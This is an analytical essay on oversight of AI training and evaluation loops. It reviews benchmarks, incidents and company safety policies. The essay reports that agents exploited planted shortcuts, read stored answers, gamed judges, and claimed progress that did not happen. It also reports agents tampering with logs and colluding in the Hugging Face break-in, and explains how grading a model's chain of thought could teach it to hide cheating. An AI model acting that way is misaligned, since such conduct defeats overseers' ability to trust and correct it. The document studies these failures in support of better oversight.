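### Shortcuts that agents were free to ignore

An audit of finished runs counts only the cheating that the judge recognises. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what to look for. Agents had to predict a value from a table of data and raise their score on a public test. There were three types of task:

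- The same people or devices appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up their earlier values instead of learning a general pattern.
- The public test contained near-copies of training rows.
- The labels were coin flips, so no honest method could beat 50%.

Seven agents each faced 180 tasks, half of which included a rule warning against exploiting leaks, duplicates and overlaps. The shortcuts did not work on a hidden test.

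| Agent | Judged to have cheated, no rule | Judged to have cheated, with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi's low figures mean little, because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept every rule in *PostTrainBench* but took a forbidden shortcut here more often than not, so a model's clean record with one kind of opportunity to cheat is poor evidence of how it will behave with another.

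The figures without the rule are debatable. A shop predicting its existing customers' spending should use what it knows about each of them, and an agent told only to maximise a score might read the task that way. The 54.0% is harder to excuse. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their runs that both judges called cheating, for instance by naming the shortcut. Requiring agents to record whether each experiment was valid made little difference (56.3% with the requirement, 55.6% without).

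Language models also made these judgements, and they could see the hidden scores. The scores were consistent with the verdicts, since on the two tasks with numerical answers, the typical error rose by about 1.0 between the public and hidden tests in runs judged as cheating, and by about 0.01 in the rest. The hidden test was therefore far better at separating real gains from false ones than a written rule was at preventing false ones.

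### Loops that rewrite a judge or a prompt

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running loops in which one language model rewrites another's instructions and keeps the version that scores best. The systems reviewed contracts and rated code. The paper is one engineer's account of a private system, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, but Wahi traces each failure to its cause.

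In some early runs, agents could open files left over from previous tests, including the expected answers. The system passed all 47 contract cases in those runs, but only 68.1% in a sealed environment. A badly written case revealed the problem, because it required the system to report a single full stop as a fatal breach of contract. No one analysing the contract honestly would do that, so any agent that passed the case must have seen the expected answer. Wahi now plants impossible cases deliberately and treats a perfect score as a sign that something is wrong. An agent could defeat this check by failing the impossible case on purpose, though Wahi has not seen one do so.

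Another loop improved its score by accident. A rewrite replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings, so the scoring program entered 3 out of 5 for each missing one. Since the experts' ratings were closer to 3 than the judge's had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop adopted the empty rubric. Only a human audit caught this. Rank and colleagues cite the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) as an example of recursive self-improvement in coding agents, and in that project too, a score rose without the improvement its designers intended.

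Human labels did not help when faulty software loaded them, even though the reviewers were independent of the system throughout. One program recorded some reviewers' findings of a violation as "no violation", so the reward counted the system's correct warnings about missing tax clauses as mistakes, and the loop deleted the rules that had produced them.

Wahi reports that senior engineers rated 15 folders of code, and a loop tuned a judge until it gave exactly their rating on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 folders, agreement was 51.9%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible, but a difference in the labels and chance may also have contributed. Only the 15 folders had human labels. A model calibrated to the engineers had labelled the other 39, so on those the judge was being compared with another model. If the judge still matched 12 of the 15, it matched only 16 of the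 39, or 41%. The 15 folders are also a small sample. Even for a judge that nobody had tuned, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric's content did not raise agreement on the full set, which fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%, a gain of five folders in a single run. In a contract task, one rewrite exploited the judge by packing the explanations with terms it favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system found defects no more precisely than before.

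Wahi responded by separating the roles in the loop. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts changes and a third reviews them, but none of them can apply a change. Fixed programs check each draft, and their rejection overrides the reviewing model's approval. Over about 50 rounds, the automatic controls rejected or reversed 13 changes. The reviewing model had approved six of these, which then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. It had read the text of each change, but nobody can tell from the text alone how a change will perform.

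### Agents that report their own progress

The same limit appears in a small pilot from Park and Choi's *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026). An agent edited a website's sign-up page to attract more users, and simulated visitors responded according to a formula the agent could not see. Park and Choi varied only who decided whether to keep each edit. Each arrangement had three runs of six edits, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups.

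| Basis for keeping an edit | Kept edits that brought no improvement | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the page and the edit | 44% | 38% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured change in sign-ups | 0%, by definition | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, so its reports could not be used to tell useful edits from harmful ones. In one run, three useful edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. Three more edits, which added customer quotes and similar material, lowered sign-ups to 91, but the agent reported each as progress.

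The stronger model had the full text of the page and a warning that decorative additions might put visitors off, but it had no information about how strongly these visitors would react. On a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements visible on the page, the same model accepted no useless edits. Its errors on the first task therefore came from missing information, as the raters' errors did when the flight-booking tool failed where they could not see it. The size of the effect is less certain, because the visitors' behaviour followed an invented formula and real visitors might behave more as the model predicted.

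A measurement that the agent cannot alter can still measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, sign-ups rose, so the edit scored as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the edit because it would bring in unverified accounts. A site owner might well agree with the model, and the number of sign-ups cannot show whether the edit was good for the site.

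### Whether the designer has to be human

Some self-training loops improve a model, and researchers disagree about why. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version, with no reward or judge. They had OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters write a billion tokens of text, trained each model on its own text, and repeated this for three rounds. When the models wrote without a prompt, the smaller one's average over six tests fell from 59.9% to 58.6% and the larger one's from 65.3% to 63.6%. Selecting texts by how predictable they were to the model brought no gain. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successes elsewhere probably come from pipelines in which human designers supply outside intelligence.

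Their data support the negative finding much better than the explanation. They never ran a pipeline designed by people, so they had no success to compare with their failures. As a control, they replaced the model's own text with existing collections. This raised the smaller model's average to 60.6% with one collection and 66.3% with another, but the larger model ended at 65.3% and 65.1%, no better than it began. The control suggests that self-written text is worse training material, but it cannot show that a useful pipeline needs a human designer.

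An Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gives a counter-example. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to train small models out of ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and invented claims. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The agents could not use text from a stronger model, and 74% of their methods drew on the small model's own outputs. For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on a hidden test, though it made the faults less common rather than eliminating them.

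So AI agents designed pipelines that worked, largely with self-generated data. The intelligence still came from outside the model in training, because Opus 4.8 is far more capable than models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. People also decided what success meant. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults, the tests, the hidden test, the limit on lost ability and the formula for the score. For each test b, the formula takes the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

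closed(b) = (score_b − baseline_b) / (1 − baseline_b)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. If a method achieves 60%, 60% and 0%, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot make up for a zero on one test by doing well on the others. Using several tests appears to have mattered, since the agents' results did not generalise when they had only one test to improve.

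People's ideas about methods mattered less. The best agent-designed method beat the best proposal from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven, because the researchers had one attempt of up to eight hours, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. In a fairer comparison, agents started from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups of runs did about equally well.

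A monitoring model flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their code. The rate is much lower than in *BAITBENCH*, but the settings differ too much for a direct comparison. Here the operating system blocked access to the hidden test, and a monitor had to approve each program before it ran. That monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

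The Anthropic blog post *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* presents the same study and says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. This overstates the benchmarks' independence, since people selected them and language models grade some of the answers. The problem matters most for faults that nobody can yet measure well. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on such tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice.

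Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the audit was not an independent test. Anthropic says it did not check whether such gains survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

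### Which settings agents could change safely

| Setting | What happened when agents controlled it | Control it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Useful results, and no cheating that depended on the choice of method | A hidden test of the trained model |
| Training data | Useful results, but some agents copied or imitated test questions | No access to test data, and a review of the code |
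| Rubric or prompt | Some rewrites suited the grader without improving the work | Correct labels, and fresh cases for each final check |
| Grader and answer files | Agents edited scoring code and read stored answers | No access |
| Decision to keep a change | Agents accepted harmful changes as progress | A measurement that the agent cannot influence |

These experiments therefore make a fairly good case for giving agents freedom over the training method, provided that someone else tests the result. Freedom over data and rubrics is also useful but needs supervision. None of the experiments let agents set the weights in a reward that combined several human ratings, or choose which outputs people would label, so they give no evidence about either.

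Most of the outside control came from programs, hidden data and other models. People designed these controls and stepped in when a number improved for a reason no program had been written to detect, as with the empty rubric. The experiments strongly support keeping the measurement beyond the agent's control, but only indirectly support using human ratings as that measurement.

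## Observation: feedback loops at AI companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' ratings to the reward for an update of GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. Users supplied judgements, and OpenAI's staff set the weights in the reward and decided whether to release the result. People therefore did all three jobs they can have in a feedback loop, but the company still released a model that it had to withdraw within days.

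### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains and reviews such updates. Its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used memory.

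The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding this sycophancy in check. User ratings probably added to the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. The ratings still had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

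Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but even careful tests of single changes can miss their combined effect. Suppose a candid answer earns 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.2 points. Any single change leaves the candid answer 1.8 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer 0.6 points ahead, so training favours it.

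OpenAI also tested the combined model before release.

| Check | What it measured | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on prepared prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
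| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and some worried more about tone and style |

The user trial was a poor check on this update because it measured user approval, which training had just rewarded. The participants were independent of OpenAI, but if users preferred agreeable answers, that preference would raise both the reward and the trial results. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

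The remaining check was the expert testers, who were uneasy but did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a risk OpenAI's staff had discussed for some time. The company chose to follow the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, mainly because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The feedback loop failed at two steps. Training rewarded agreeable answers too much, and OpenAI then gave users' approval more weight than expert testers' doubts when it decided to release the update. The second failure matters more to the case for human oversight, because the people who could have stopped the update had already received a warning, though a vague one. Testers might say that many good updates feel slightly off, and OpenAI does not report how often such doubts turn out to be unfounded.

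OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and watched early usage over the weekend. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so very many people were exposed to the model even though OpenAI withdrew it quickly.

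In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Willison (2025) called that post relatively thin, but compared the longer account to a good postmortem of a service outage. Even in the longer account, the company presents its diagnosis as an early assessment. The account does not include results from a training run without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the damage came from user ratings and how much from the other changes.

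OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trial results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users to give direct feedback. The change to the blocking rule is the most relevant to external calibration, because the testers' judgement was already independent of the model but had too little influence on the decision to launch.

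### Grading the reasoning by mistake

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Reading it can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the final answer. In 2025, OpenAI described a monitoring model that read an agent's reasoning and actions during programming tasks and very successfully flagged attempts to subvert the tests. In that training run, the agent discovered two reward hacks that affected nearly all of the training environments, and OpenAI staff noticed both.

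A model's written reasoning is a fragile source of evidence. Suppose a model writes "I'll fake the test result" in its reasoning, and a grader that reads the sentence gives a low score. The model can raise its score by doing the work honestly, or by faking the result without writing the sentence. Training rewards both changes, so it can produce a model that still cheats but no longer reveals it. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from graders.

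In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during part of the training of several recent models, it had accidentally given some graders, which were language models, access to the reasoning of the model they were scoring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read an early draft of the disclosure and published an assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, OpenAI found the error by building software that detects such grading and running it over past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

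OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have done substantial harm. The review describes three kinds of evidence:

- Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores.
- A measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
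- In experiments on the effects of grading reasoning, the pressure did not noticeably change the properties that the researchers examined. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

Redwood mostly agreed. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern its reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying the models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning and have slightly different prompts might plausibly disagree 3% of the time. That much noise could hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

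In Redwood's example of what might go undetected, a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that an affected grader scores, and the grader marks down only those. With 1.5% of all attempts affected, this happens in 15 attempts per million (the review prints a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error). The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the general measure would not change. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind.

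Whether so little pressure could change a model depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood roughly guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case fifteen millionths would still be 150 million tokens. The experiments in OpenAI's disclosure are reassuring about the properties they tested, but a rare admission of bad goals might disappear faster than, for example, an expression of confidence. Redwood thinks that even a model affected this way would probably reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out. Developers would mainly lose early evidence of what the model was inclined to do.

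Redwood and OpenAI disagree more about how far readers should rely on OpenAI's word. After reading Redwood's first comments, OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. The published evidence looks reasonable to a reader who assumes the unpublished details support it, but Redwood says it would not convince one who assumes OpenAI selected evidence in its own favour.

Human ratings of the answers were very unlikely to expose this error, because it was in what the graders could see, and an answer can look the same either way. Someone had to inspect the configuration itself, which outsiders could not do. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood had praised OpenAI in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* for seemingly avoiding the mistake.

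The people in charge of the configuration found their error and acted on it, which counts in favour of human control. But the error had already affected several released models, and the new detection software protects only later runs. Redwood also warns that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones, which could pass on any habit of leaving things out. Redwood thinks this may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, as may ordinary rewards for the final answer, which can also change how a model reasons.

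### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. The test was an evaluation, so its scores were meant to measure the agents rather than update them.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on their six days of work at the company's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR. METR found that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the evaluation scored them. Greenblatt describes how the agents worked together for days to make the scorer accept cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs.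 About 1,200 agents communicated without authorisation, although each was supposed to work in its own isolated environment.

Some of the test problems were impossible to solve, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). A training run on those problems could have reinforced only cheating. The incident is therefore evidence for keeping scoring systems and their records out of an agent's reach, but it does not show what the agents had learned from earlier rewards. Earlier training may have rewarded attention to graders, but testing that would require the training data.

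Weeks before the investigators reported, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the test, based on OpenAI's announcement. That explanation of the motive did not last. The motive affects the remedy because locking away the answers would stop an agent trying to copy them, but an agent studying the scorer would still have reason to look for other ways in.

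According to Mother Jones, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because they did not have time to analyse the whole record themselves. They did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from it, but thinks this will probably change with future models. The human inquiry thus depended partly on a participant's reading of the evidence, and so had the same weakness as a rater who follows an AI assistant.

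### Why incidents do not give a failure rate

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. Readers cannot calculate a meaningful rate from this count without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how closely they were monitored. A company that monitors its agents closely may record more incidents than one that monitors them less closely.

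The GPT-4o update also has no comparison group. OpenAI did not release one version based on the testers' advice and another based on the users' ratings, and it changed several parts of training at once. Laboratory experiments give better evidence about causes because they can vary one part and hold the rest fixed, although their models are smaller and their users are often simulated.

The public record understates both how often feedback loops work and how often they fail. If a rater notices invented references and a colleague corrects the reward before release, there is no incident to report. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, but in its account of one failure it did not say how many bad versions the same checks had stopped. Some failures also stay hidden. Millions of users could see the flattery, but the accidental grading became public only because OpenAI searched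 its own records and chose to publish what it found.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, inquiries into the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and study their training data to help establish causes. To learn how often human checks work, companies would also have to record audits that found nothing and corrections that nobody outside the company noticed.

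### Whether human control keeps pace

People may have full authority over training and still lack the time to use it well. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the second. As Anthropic uses the term, humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

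Neither figure measures the quality of that supervision. A company whose engineers read every line of Claude's code could report the same 80% as one whose engineers approved it without reading it. If the amount of work grew fivefold while total review hours stayed the same, reviewers would have a fifth as much time for each piece, though people would still formally be in charge.

OpenAI's statements have the same gap. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says the company aims to build automated researchers that work "under human supervision". He writes that agents can already do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening. He asks governments to preserve meaningful human control but does not say how much checking that would require.

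Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued more specifically that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement-learning run at the frontier. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration and admits that AI may not reach the rigour of those industries.

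Several of OpenAI's proposed guidelines concern who controls the reward. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists manual review of training data alongside cleaning by AI agents, graders that penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines would also bar automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, which OpenAI had earlier let them see by accident. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

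According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Companies should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model to generate data or grade other models, so that they can remove its influence.

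An individual veto would have suited the GPT-4o case, where a few people had doubts but the averages looked good. But the reviewers would include research managers, who may want the run to continue, as well as the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI would also make those responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. That helps only if the company judges them on the quality of the evidence as well as on the finished model.

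OpenAI has shown that it will interrupt training. In August 2026 it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment because capabilities might advance faster than its safety work, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. In September it halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The same report describes a new control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

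By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required models to pass a safety review before each new stage of use, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are costly, so they are better evidence of human authority than a statement of principle. However, their main purpose is to contain dangerous behaviour. A fast stop control limits the harm once somebody has noticed a problem, but people may never notice a reward that slightly favours persuasive mistakes.

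Outside assessment could help with that. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from within the company. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. It can sample the model's attempts during training. Apollo Research will test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests.

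The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may say how the cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The projects are short, the assessors can speak only to some of the staff, and none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge.

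The company's leaders have since accepted that keeping AI under human control may require limiting its capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to restrict how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a well-aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it does. To cross the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that it can still monitor the model. OpenAI chose this condition because it finds monitoring harder as models improve.

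The threshold would rest largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.
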